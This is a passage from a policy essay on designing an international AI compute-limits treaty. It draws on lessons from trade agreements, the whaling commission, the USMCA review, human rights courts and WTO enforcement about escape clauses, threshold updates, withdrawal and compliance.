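The Montreal Protocol's trade limits may be a better place to start. They applied to every outsider, including states that had never joined, so they gave states a reason to join as well as a reason to stay. By contrast, a state can avoid the MIRI draft's duty to surrender chips by never joining, although the draft's export limits and protective actions would still apply. An AI agreement could begin with shared computing and limits on outsiders, and add the harsher measures later. For example, it could require multi-party licences only on chips made after its third year, once engineers from each side had tried to break the locks. A state would then have more to lose by leaving as its older chips gradually wore out. But this schedule would give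 the least protection in the first years, when a leading state would still have most of its unlocked chips.

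## Letting the terms change so that governments need not leave

Rewards and penalties work best on a government that can live with a treaty's terms. If the terms stop suiting it and it cannot lawfully change them, its options are to leave or cheat. Norway and Japan offer a fairly clean comparison on whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the middle of the decade. Under its founding treaty, a member that objects in time is exempt from a new rule. Norway objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It spent some three decades trying to get the ban lifted, then left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. The right to object probably kept Norway in, but it also exempted one of the countries that most wanted to hunt.

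Governments would need to be able to both loosen and tighten the limits in an AI agreement. A government that came to think the danger was exaggerated would want looser limits. But a fixed compute limit would get weaker every year as algorithms improved, so it would also need tightening.

### The tools

Five tools matter most here:

- An escape clause lets a party set aside a duty for a time, on stated conditions.
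- A scheduled review brings the parties together at fixed intervals to examine how the treaty is working. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years and have never amended its text.
- A technical annex holds lists or numbers that members can change by a lighter procedure than the main text. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, can tighten deadlines for chemicals already on its lists without a new round of ratification.
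- An opt-out exempts a party from a new rule, as it did Norway.
- A fixed term with renewal makes the parties decide at a set date whether to continue.

Helfer points out that tools a state can use alone, such as escape clauses, usually reduce the risk only for that state, while collective tools reduce it for every state. Negotiators can substitute one tool for another, since a treaty that is easy to leave needs fewer exceptions. Where the formal tools are missing or too awkward to use, governments improvise by withholding money, interpreting the text in their own favor or skipping meetings.

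### Why a costly exception can save a bargain

The best-known argument for escape clauses is in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), by the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner. A government that signs a trade agreement does not know how much pressure it will later face from industries that compete with imports. In most years the pressure is mild and the government prefers to keep its promise, but occasionally a slump or a surge of imports makes protecting an industry worth more to it than the whole agreement. If the agreement allows no exceptions, the government then breaks it, its partners retaliate, and the agreement may collapse. Governments that foresee this will promise less at the start, or not sign.

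An escape clause lets a government suspend its promise if it accepts a burden, such as compensating its partners. Because the burden is heavy, the government uses the clause only when the pressure to break its promise is severe. Its partners can infer from its willingness to accept the burden that it wants to keep the agreement, and cooperation resumes when the pressure falls.

Suppose membership is worth 50 to a government over the coming years, and protecting an industry would gain it 5 in a normal year and 80 in a crisis. Without an exception, it complies in normal years but breaks the treaty in a crisis, because 80 is more than 50. If one year in ten brings a crisis, the treaty has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. Now suppose an exception lets the government protect the industry if it gives up 20 in return. It still complies in normal years, because it would lose 20 to gain 5.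 In a crisis it uses the exception and keeps its membership, because losing 20 is better than losing 50. The amount it gives up has to be between 5 and 50. If the amount were 3, the government would use the exception every year, and if it were 60, the government would break the treaty in a crisis instead.

### What happened to trade safeguards

Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, let a member raise trade barriers temporarily if unforeseen developments led to imports that seriously injured its producers. If the member did not compensate the exporting countries, they could withdraw trade concessions of about equal value. Members used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994.

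Drawing on work by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, Helfer reports that governments used the safeguard clause more over time, while the compensation and retaliation that followed its use dwindled until they hardly mattered. Governments also bypassed the clause through deals that restricted a single exporter, whereas a safeguard was supposed to apply to all of them. In 1981, for example, Japan agreed under American pressure to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. WTO members banned such deals when they rewrote the safeguard rules in 1995.

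In trade, governments came to rely instead on conditions for using an exception. A state now has to show that its circumstances justify the exception, and other members can challenge it at the WTO. Members successfully challenged the emergency tariffs that the United States put on steel in March 2002, and the United States lifted them in December 2003. It therefore protected its steel industry for about twenty months even though it lost the case.

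Pelc worries that members will abuse broad exceptions until the treaty "loses its credibility and becomes irrelevant". Evidence from human rights treaties, many of which let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, suggests that the risk of abuse depends on who uses the exception. Helfer describes a study he co-authored, covering 1976 to 2007, in which stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to suspend rights formally. They generally said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak, governments that used the clause tended to renew the suspension year after year without giving these details. Helfer concludes that these clauses seem to matter least in the places where people most need them.

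A more basic problem for AI is that a model trained under an exception still exists when the exception ends, whereas a government can raise a tariff and lower it again. A large data centre could pass the MIRI draft's limit in about seven hours, and no later payment would restore the bargain. An AI agreement should therefore have no escape clause for its central ban. It could have one for duties that a state can suspend without much lasting harm, such as Scher and colleagues' requirement to update the register of large chip clusters every 90 days, which would allow a state to file late after an earthquake.

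The MIRI draft requires advance permission for training runs above its limit. Its technical body may authorise them for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe, and either the United States or China can veto the permission. Getting permission is slower than using an escape clause, but it suits training runs because nobody can undo them.

### The North American trade review

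The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, has a sixteen-year term with reviews. At the first review, after six years, the agreement gets a new sixteen-year term if all three governments say they want one. If one refuses, the agreement stays in force for the remaining ten years, with a review every year, and the three can still renew it at any point. Any of them can also leave on six months' notice. American negotiators had first proposed that the agreement lapse after five years unless all three renewed it, and the longer term was a compromise.

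The first joint review took place on 1 July 2026. Mexico asked for the full extension, and Canada also wanted renewal. Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, had played down the risk of a refusal, saying, "Your worst-case scenario is that it continues for 10 years" (Xinhua, *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension*, 2026). The United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form (Lawder, *US declines to extend North American trade deal*, 2026). It wanted stricter rules on how much of a car or other industrial product must come from North America, barriers to countries outside the agreement benefiting from it, and smaller trade deficits. President Trump had said he was unsure whether he wanted the deal to survive (Rice, *Greer Works to Salvage North American Trade Deal*, 2026).

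Five months later, the three governments have neither renewed the agreement nor ended it. By November the United States was taxing about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 percent (Mendoza 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met Trump for just under twenty minutes on 18 November and described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). In early December the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the three countries might reach an interim deal at the coming G20 summit (EconoTimes 2026, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*).

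The review gave some leverage to the United States, the party most willing to leave, but most American leverage came from elsewhere. The previous North American trade agreement had no end date, and Trump still forced a renegotiation in 2017 by threatening to withdraw. The 50 percent tariffs do not depend on the review either. The review clause did soften the dispute, because the American refusal to extend the agreement left it with ten years to run, whereas a withdrawal would have taken effect in six months. But the agreement expires unless every party agrees to extend it, which favours the government that would lose least if it ended, and the yearly reviews let that government renew its demands every July. Although the case is too recent to support firm conclusions, it is one more reason to give an AI agreement unlimited duration.

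### How a compute threshold ages

If a compute threshold is left unchanged, though, increasingly capable models can be trained without reaching it. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Matching a model that took 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began would then take one twenty-seventh as much, about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, at the first review conference three years later. After about 4.2 years it would take 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold.

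A factor of three is probably too low. It comes from data on language models up to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses that estimate, a halving every 8.4 months, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. Since 2023, developers have put far more effort into post-training, the later stage in which they teach a model to reason, among other things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) counts all training and gives a best guess of a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent interval from two to fifty.

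The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, has since published a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. In the team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher took a series of capability scores and, for each, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least computation so far. The computation needed to reach a given score fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average of about 60. Scher expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a factor of about 1.6 a year if the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.

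| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | FLOP needed after three years to match a 10^24 run | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10^23 | 9.8 |
| 2.7 times | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 5.1 × 10^22 | 4.7 |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10^21 | 2.0 |
| 20 times | MIRI Technical Governance Team | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.5 |

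Epoch's estimate of tenfold a year is the most suitable for a treaty, because it is recent and counts every stage of training. At that rate, the gap between the draft's two thresholds would close a year before the first review conference. At that point, sixteen unmonitored H100s would need about eighteen days to match a run that had been at the limit of the ban, and by the time of the conference they would need less than two.

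The ban itself would weaken just as fast. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If training became ten times more efficient each year, an approved run at the 10^24 limit could produce an equally capable model after two years.

Members could lower the thresholds, but they would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. Even with a threefold reduction each year, a limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

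These rates come from years when computing budgets were growing and research was unrestricted, so progress under an agreement might be slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. That conclusion relies on extending trends from experiments of up to about 10^18 FLOP to 10^23 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that capabilities could stagnate if training runs stopped growing, although researchers might then find algorithms better suited to small runs. The MIRI draft's limits on research might slow progress further.

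Other evidence points the opposite way. Epoch thinks much of the measured gain comes from better data, including material that stronger models generate. DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the computation. Existing large models, which the draft leaves in use, could help train small new ones in the same way. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at their assumed rate. Given this uncertainty, members should review the thresholds at least once a year.

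### Who may change the numbers

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement makes its numerical limits easier to change than its articles. Its technical body can propose new thresholds, which any member of the Executive Council can veto. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's Director-General can immediately change the thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

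Article XIV covers amendments to the articles themselves, which take effect once all Council members agree. Other parties may suggest amendments and attend the review conferences but have no vote. The conferences take place every three years, though Scher and colleagues say they may need to be more frequent.

The main danger in these rules is deadlock. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also blocks tightening. If the Director-General made an emergency cut and China refused to approve it, the old threshold would return after thirty days. At Epoch's rate, that threshold would be ten times weaker after a year of argument, so a government that wanted looser limits could get them by stalling. Several emergency cuts lapsing in a row would be an early sign of this.

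An opt-out from amendments would give parties without a Council seat an alternative to leaving. This would be tolerable if the state opting out had few chips, but not if it could train a frontier model.

Finke focuses on when to loosen the limits. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Finke's agreement would create a new organisation and give it five years to propose such conditions, which the parties would have to approve. The conditions would have to cover preparedness for AI that escapes human control, for catastrophic misuse and for severe social disruption.

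Good conditions for lifting limits are hard to write. One possible condition is that paid testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. In Finke's example, developers opened such a challenge to the public, and several people defeated the safeguards on all ten test cases within five days. Another is a period without AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. Finke ranks accuracy (how well a condition reflects the real level of risk) above respect for sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent.

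If the parties cannot agree on conditions within five years, they may extend the agreement for two more or end it. The agreement could therefore lapse while the danger remains. As with the USMCA, one important party's refusal to extend could be enough to end it, and the state that expects to win a race has the least reason to extend. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead when unanimity looks unlikely, but that group would surely include the United States and China.

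Finke also provides for raising the limit but not lowering it, while accepting that AI would keep improving beneath it. If AI improved threefold each year, an unchanged limit would be 243 times weaker after five years. If it improved tenfold each year, the limit would be 100,000 times weaker.

Negotiators could combine the two plans. The agreement would have no expiry date, and each year its thresholds would fall by the efficiency gain that the technical body had measured, unless the United States and China agreed on another figure. Neither country could then weaken the ban by stalling. The draft already lets the technical body test models from approved training runs, which would supply some of the data for that measurement. Finke's organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the parties could not agree on them, the limits would continue.

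No treaty has tried this kind of schedule for AI, so the case for it is plausible but untested. Governments may also hesitate to sign an agreement that grows stricter without their consent. A cap on how far the thresholds can fall each year, perhaps a factor of five, would reassure them, although at Epoch's rate the ban would still become half as strict each year. Domestic law is another obstacle. In 2006 a US appeals court held that decisions made by the ozone treaty's members after ratification were not law that US courts could enforce. Congress would therefore need to write the formula for lowering the thresholds into the statute, or American companies could argue that only the original number bound them.

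## What human rights courts do when states ignore them or leave

Even a treaty with adjustable terms will produce disputes, and governments will lose some of them. Human rights courts have ruled against states thousands of times without being able to force them to comply, so their record shows how governments respond to losing. Most states pay the compensation ordered, and many eventually change their laws. But when a ruling threatens their hold on power, some governments ignore it, and some stop people from bringing further cases.

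### From judgment to execution in Europe

All 46 members of the Council of Europe are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Anyone who thinks a member has violated their rights can bring a case against it in the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, normally after trying that country's courts. Article 46 of the Convention requires a state that loses to carry out the judgment, which is called execution. The state may have to pay compensation, put things right for the person who sued (by releasing a prisoner or reopening a trial, for example) and change the law or practice that caused the violation.

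The Court leaves supervision to the Committee of Ministers, where the members' foreign ministers or their representatives sit. According to the Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers* (2026), the usual timetable is as follows:

- The state normally has three months to pay compensation after the judgment becomes final.
- Within six months it must send the Committee an action plan with a timetable, or a report on what it has already done.
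- If it sends nothing, it gets a reminder. After three more months of unexplained silence, officials propose the case for enhanced supervision, which brings it before the Committee for detailed discussion.
- The Committee closes the case once it is satisfied with the measures taken.

Since 2010 the Committee has also had an infringement procedure, under Article 46(4), for states that refuse to comply with a judgment. By a two-thirds vote (31 of the 46 members), the Committee can ask the Court to rule on whether the state has failed to comply. If the Court finds that it has, it sends the case back to the Committee to consider what to do. The Convention does not provide for fines, so the only heavier penalties are suspension and expulsion from the Council of Europe.

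### Mammadov and Kavala

The Committee has used the infringement procedure twice, each time over a prisoner. Azerbaijan arrested Ilgar Mammadov, an opposition politician, in February 2013. In May 2014 the Court found that the authorities had detained him to silence or punish him for criticising the government. He was still in prison in December 2017, when the Committee asked the Court for an infringement ruling. An Azerbaijani court released him in August 2018, before the Court ruled. The Court found Azerbaijan in breach in May 2019, Azerbaijan's Supreme Court acquitted Mammadov in April 2020, and the Committee closed his case that September.

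Türkiye has held Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights defender, since 18 October 2017. Prosecutors accused him of trying to overthrow the government through the Gezi Park protests of 2013 and the attempted coup of 2016. The European Court of Human Rights called for his immediate release in December 2019. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers began infringement proceedings in February 2022. An Istanbul court sentenced Kavala to life imprisonment that April, and in July the European Court found that Türkiye had breached its obligation to comply with the 2019 judgment.

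Kavala remained in prison. In a third judgment, on 25 August, the European Court of Human Rights (2026) held by 15 votes to 2 that Türkiye must release him as soon as possible and that his conviction was null and void under the Convention. The Committee asked Türkiye to report on its plans by 14 October and said it would consider further action by December (Council of Europe, *H46-39 Kavala v. Türkiye (Application No. 28749/18)*, 2026). On 13 October, an Istanbul court refused Kavala a retrial (Deniz, *Osman Kavala'nın yeniden yargılanma talebi reddedildi*, 2026). A second court upheld the refusal in November because he had not exhausted his remedies in Türkiye, an argument the European Court had already rejected (Bianet, *Yargı, AİHM'nin Osman Kavala'yı tahliye kararına uymayı bir kez daha reddetti*, 2026). His lawyers have since filed a complaint about the refusals with the council that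 oversees Turkish judges, and have applied to the justice ministry (Bianet, *Osman Kavala’nın avukatlarından HSK'ya suç duyurusu, Bakanlığa başvuru*, 2026).

The procedure may have helped to free Mammadov, who was released eight months after the Committee started it, but it has not freed Kavala. One likely reason is that the remaining penalties are too drastic to be credible threats. Expelling Türkiye would eventually deprive everyone else in the country of the Court's protection, so the Turkish government can reasonably expect the other members to hesitate. In a similar case, the Committee again urged Türkiye in September to free two Kurdish politicians, Selahattin Demirtaş and Figen Yüksekdağ, and suggested doing so under a new law linked to the disarmament of the militant group PKK (Council of Europe, *H46-42 Selahattin Demirtaş (No. 2) group v. Turkey (Application No. 14305/17)*, 2026).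 If they are freed, the peace process may have done more to free them than the Court.

### The backlog and the money

Such open defiance is unusual, and slow reform is much more common. The Committee classes a case as leading if it reveals a problem that needs a general remedy, and as repetitive if the problem is already known. Member states had 1,162 leading cases pending at the end of 2025, slightly more than a year earlier, and 526 of them (45 percent) had been pending for more than five years. The Committee closed 194 leading cases during the year, 20 percent more than in 2024, and 85 of those had taken more than five years.

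A case may still be pending because the government is halfway through a difficult reform, rather than ignoring the ruling. Switzerland, for example, has strengthened its climate law since it lost a case brought by a group of older women, though the Committee is still supervising the case. But a state can also take formal steps without fixing the problem. In 2023 the Court found that Turkish courts had treated the use of a messaging app called ByLock as enough to prove membership of a terrorist organisation. After further rulings on the same problem, Turkish courts agreed to reopen 1,499 cases, but by October 2026 only 24 had ended in a final acquittal. The others were still before the courts, so it is too early to say how many will end in acquittal. These are the Turkish government's own figures, reported in *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions*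 (2026) by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group critical of that government.

States are better at paying the compensation the Court awards. In 2025 the Court awarded €99.6 million against member states, including €69.1 million against Romania. States made 599 payments on time that year (about 72 percent) and 232 late. At the end of the year the Committee was still waiting for confirmation of payment in 1,066 cases. Many of these were against Ukraine, where the war makes it hard to find and pay people.

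Azerbaijan stopped cooperating more abruptly. It made only two submissions to the Committee in 2025, the last on 18 March. Its on-time payments fell from 25 in 2024 to one in 2025, and the number of its cases that the Committee closed fell from 70 to 7. Azerbaijan is still a party to the Convention, and its formal obligations have not changed.

### Russia after expulsion

Russia ratified the Convention in 1998 and for years complied in part. It usually paid compensation, and after a 2009 judgment about Russian officials who ignored their own courts' orders, it passed a law to compensate the people affected. But it never paid the €1.87 billion that the Court awarded in 2014 to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, in a case separate from their arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. A 2015 law allowed Russia's Constitutional Court to declare the European Court's rulings unenforceable,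 and that court did so with the Yukos award in 2017.

The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Convention bound Russia for six more months, until 16 September. The Court can still rule on anything Russia did before that date, and the Committee still supervises compliance with its judgments. In 2025 the Committee received 158 new judgments against Russia, including one that held Russia responsible for shooting down passenger flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

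Russia stopped communicating with the Council of Europe about judgments in March 2022 and passed laws that June to obstruct their execution. The Committee closed 133 Russian cases in 2021, three in 2022 and none since. At the end of 2025, 3,025 Russian cases were pending, almost 44 percent of the Committee's total, and Russia owed more than €3 billion including interest. The Court's awards against Russia from 2016 to 2025 total only about €371 million, so most of the debt is probably the Yukos award and the interest on it.

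Russia's legal duties continued after its expulsion but had almost no practical effect. The Committee keeps a public register of what Russia owes in cases brought by other states, which might be useful in a future peace settlement or under a different Russian government. Until then, the other members have no Russian money to collect and no membership benefits left to withdraw.

Expulsion also freed Russia from the Convention for everything it did after 16 September 2022. This seriously harmed Russians who needed the Court, though it made the other members no less safe. Expulsion would be worse in an AI agreement, because it would lift the training limit for the state that had broken it. The agreement should therefore let members suspend a violator's votes and its access to shared computing while keeping its obligations in force.

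### Concessions over migration

Members have also put pressure on the Court without leaving. In May 2025 the leaders of nine states, led by Denmark and Italy, published an open letter complaining that the Court's reading of the Convention made it too hard to expel foreign criminals. In December, 27 of the 46 members signed a joint statement asking for more freedom in migration cases. All 46 agreed to prepare a political declaration on the subject for their ministers' meeting in Chișinău the following May. Such a declaration can influence the judges but not overrule them.

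In Britain, Reform UK has promised to withdraw from the Convention, and the Conservatives adopted the same policy in October 2025. The Labour government chose to stay and announced legislation to narrow how British courts apply the right to family life in immigration cases. *The assault on international adjudication and the limits of withdrawal* (McLachlan, 2019) describes an earlier round of the dispute, over votes for prisoners and the conduct of British troops abroad. In 2017 the Conservatives promised to put troops beyond the Court's reach but left the question of withdrawal until after Brexit.

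The Council of Europe made concessions in that earlier round. At Britain's urging, members agreed to add to the Convention's preamble a reminder that national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights. In 2005, the Court had ruled against Britain's blanket ban on prisoners voting. The Committee closed the case in 2018 after Britain made only small changes, such as letting some prisoners vote while on temporary release.

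Britain stayed, and none of the nine states behind the 2025 letter has left, so concessions may help. But Britain also has other reasons to stay. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland, relies on the Convention. Britain's trade agreement with the EU also lets the EU end cooperation on policing and criminal justice as soon as a British withdrawal from the Convention takes effect. Nobody can tell how much these reasons, rather than the concessions, kept Britain in. The concessions did not settle the argument. Within seven years of the prisoner-voting compromise, two British parties were promising to leave.

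An AI agreement could copy the link in the trade agreement and make it automatic. For example, contracts for shared computing could end when a state's withdrawal took effect, without requiring a decision that its allies might block.

### Closing the route to the African Court

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, in Arusha, Tanzania, can hear complaints from individuals and campaign groups only if the state concerned has made a separate declaration accepting them. By 2020, 34 states had ratified the protocol that created the court. Only twelve have ever made the declaration, and five of those have withdrawn it. Tardzenyuy (2026), in *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power*, sets out what led to each withdrawal:

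| State | Date of withdrawal | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Early 2016 | The court was about to hear the case of a jailed opposition leader, Victoire Ingabire |
| Tanzania | November 2019 | Repeated rulings against it, more than against any other state |
| Benin | 2020 | The court ordered it to halt the transfer of a disputed property |
| Côte d'Ivoire | April 2020 | The court ordered it to suspend arrest warrants against a presidential candidate, Guillaume Soro |
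| Tunisia | March 2025 | Rulings on judicial independence, the constitution and detained politicians |

Côte d'Ivoire withdrew within days of the court's order. It then tried Soro in his absence and sentenced him to 20 years in prison, which kept him out of the election.

Five withdrawals out of twelve is a very high rate compared with the one withdrawal per 21 ratifications that Helfer counted across multilateral treaties. Tardzenyuy thinks these governments behaved rationally, accepting the court's oversight only until it threatened their power. The timing supports this, especially for Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire. A turn away from democracy does not seem enough by itself to make a state withdraw, since Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have had military coups since 2020 and were still allowing individual complaints at the end of 2025.

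The declaration has no exit terms, so the court had to supply some. When Rwanda withdrew, the court decided that a withdrawal takes effect after twelve months, by analogy with the Vienna Convention's default, and does not affect cases already under way. It later found that Rwanda had violated some of Ingabire's rights. But after the twelve months, nobody else in Rwanda could bring a case, so the government still got most of what it wanted.

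All five states remain bound by the African human rights charter and by the court's protocol. In theory, people there can still reach the court indirectly, because the African Commission, a separate body that examines complaints, can refer cases to it. The Commission has done so only three times. Tardzenyuy also notes that judges who fear more withdrawals may go easy on the remaining states.

### The tribunal that its members shut down

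Governments in Southern Africa closed the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc. In November 2008, the tribunal had ruled in favour of Mike Campbell and other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized. It found that Zimbabwe had denied them access to its courts and discriminated against them by race, and that it owed them compensation. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal reported it to the summit of SADC leaders.

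The leaders sided with Zimbabwe. In 2010 they suspended the tribunal by stopping new cases and leaving judges' posts unfilled. In 2014 they adopted a new protocol that would allow only states to bring cases. No government had to withdraw, because together the leaders could change or neglect a court that one of them disliked. The supervisors were heads of government, any of whom might lose the next case. An AI agreement would run the same risk if the states under investigation could decline to appoint inspectors or judges. It should keep officials in office until their successors arrive and fund them for several years at a time.

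### Leaving the Inter-American Court

The American Convention on Human Rights also lets states choose whether to accept its court's jurisdiction, but states have found it harder to leave the court while staying in the convention. Peru tried in 1999, while cases against it were pending. The Inter-American Court ruled that a state could end the court's jurisdiction over it only by leaving the whole convention. Peru stayed in the convention and resumed cooperation with the court in 2001, after President Fujimori fell from power.

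Trinidad and Tobago gave notice in May 1998 that it would leave the American Convention on Human Rights, and it left a year later. It wanted to carry out death sentences, but the Privy Council in London, its highest court of appeal, had ruled that hanging someone after about five years on death row would normally be inhuman, and appeals to the Inter-American human rights bodies could use up that time. In 2002 the Inter-American Court still ruled against it over death sentences from its time as a member. Venezuela gave notice in September 2012, after years of adverse rulings, and left a year later. Its opposition-led National Assembly tried to rejoin in 2019, but the assembly did not control the government and could not carry out the court's rulings.

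### Does an optional court bring in more members?

A common argument holds that making a court optional brings more states into a treaty but also makes it easier for them to leave the court. The first claim is plausible, though nobody can observe how many states would have joined a compulsory system. Britain ratified the European Convention in 1951 but allowed individual complaints only from 1966. France ratified it in 1974 and allowed them from 1981. Both might have joined later if they had had to accept individual complaints immediately. In Africa, almost three times as many states have ratified the court's protocol as have accepted individual complaints.

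Europe also shows that a compulsory court does not necessarily deter states from joining. By 1990 every party had accepted the Court's jurisdiction and the right of individuals to bring complaints, and in 1998 both became compulsory. Membership of the Council of Europe then grew from 40 to 47, partly because governments saw it as a step towards joining the EU. Russia is the only state to have left since then, and it was already facing expulsion over its war in Ukraine. Before that, only Greece had left, in 1969, when its military government was about to face suspension. It returned in 1974.

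| Court | Must parties accept it? | Can a state leave only the court? | Who supervises execution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | Yes, since 1998 | No | Committee of Ministers |
| Inter-American | No | No | The court itself |
| African, for individual complaints | No | Yes, on 12 months' notice | African Union's Executive Council |
| Southern African, until 2010 | Yes | No, but members closed it | Summit of leaders |

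Optional jurisdiction alone does not seem to explain why states leave, because the Inter-American Court is optional too, and only two of the twenty-odd states that have accepted it have left, compared with five of twelve in Africa. An important difference is that an American state can leave the court only by giving up the whole convention. Tardzenyuy similarly blames the African system's problems more on states' ability to withdraw their consent than on their initial choice about whether to give it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a few cases and the two groups of countries differ in other ways.

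If a treaty doesn't let a state leave only its court, the state may leave the whole treaty, as Trinidad and Tobago did. An AI agreement could let states without frontier developers join first and accept compulsory rulings later, perhaps in return for shared computing. After accepting them, a state could escape the rulings only by leaving the agreement. The United States and China should accept rulings from the start, because their compliance matters most and either could otherwise wait until it was about to lose a case.

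### Domestic courts as enforcers

National courts can call on police to enforce rulings, which international courts cannot do. In 2013, South Africa's Constitutional Court confirmed that Zimbabwean farmers could enforce a costs order from the SADC tribunal against property that Zimbabwe owned in Cape Town. In 2018, the same court held that President Zuma had acted unlawfully by helping to suspend the tribunal and signing the protocol that closed it to individuals.

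National courts can also slow a withdrawal. McLachlan argues that leaving an international court affects every other member, so no government should do it by executive decision alone. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held by eight to three that the government needed Parliament's approval to begin leaving the EU. That same year, a South African court blocked the country's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court because parliament had not approved it, and the government revoked its notice.

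But domestic courts work best where the government already obeys them. Turkish law allowed the Istanbul courts to reopen Kavala's case, but they rejected his requests. In its August judgment, the European Court found that structural weaknesses exposed Turkish courts to political influence. Chinese courts would be no more likely to stop a training run that the leadership wanted. American courts are more independent but often avoid disputes over treaties. In 1979, the US Supreme Court declined to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan.

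### What an AI agreement can borrow

The biggest difference between human rights treaties and AI agreements is that AI limits are reciprocal. When Türkiye keeps Kavala in prison, Germany and France lose little and could not sensibly retaliate by jailing their own dissidents, so they have little reason to risk a quarrel with an ally. But if the United States ignored a ruling on an illegal training run, China would lose part of what it had bargained for and could lift its own limits in response. The poor record of politically sensitive human rights rulings is therefore too pessimistic a forecast for AI. Reciprocity also makes an AI agreement more fragile, because one ignored ruling against a leading state could end it, whereas the European Convention still works for other countries despite more than 3,000 pending Russian cases.

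An AI agreement would also differ in who needs to be able to complain. Human rights courts depend on individuals because governments seldom sue each other over how they treat their own people. Under an AI agreement, rival governments would have strong reason to complain if they could find out about violations. The agreement could therefore leave out a general right for individuals to sue, and so avoid the kind of case that drove African governments away. It would still need a protected way for engineers to report a hidden training run to inspectors.

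Europe's timetable would be far too slow for a ruling on AI training. A state can go nine months without sending an action plan before officials propose closer supervision. On the earlier assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, some 900 times the MIRI draft's limit. The ruling would have to order the state to stop the chips within hours and admit inspectors within a day or two. A six-month plan would suit only slower changes, such as hiring staff for an underfunded regulator.

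Supervision by other governments would also need different voting rules. The Committee of Ministers can overrule the accused state because it needs only 31 of 46 votes. On the MIRI draft's two-member Executive Council, a ruling against either member would deadlock, as would a decision on where a departing member's chips should go. The human rights record offers no solution, because no human rights court has had to supervise a treaty between two rivals.

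The rule that pending cases survive withdrawal carries over to AI agreements and is easy to include, but Russia's example shows that it needs a way to be enforced. Each state could deposit money with a neutral bank when it joined and get it back only after the last case arising from its membership had closed. Even $10 billion would not deter a government that expected a decisive lead in AI, but it could cover compensation for lesser breaches. It would also give a state that left over the cost of inspections a reason to settle its cases first. The idea is plausible, but no human rights treaty has tried it.

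## What happens when trade rulings are enforced by retaliation

If Brazil proves that American subsidies break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), it can eventually raise its tariffs on American goods. This is called authorised retaliation. A member withdraws treaty benefits from a violator under the treaty's own procedure, which also caps the amount. The WTO, which has 166 members, has worked this way since 1995. Members of an AI agreement could similarly withhold chips or computing time from a violator, but one WTO member has disabled the WTO's enforcement system without leaving the organisation.

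### From complaint to retaliation

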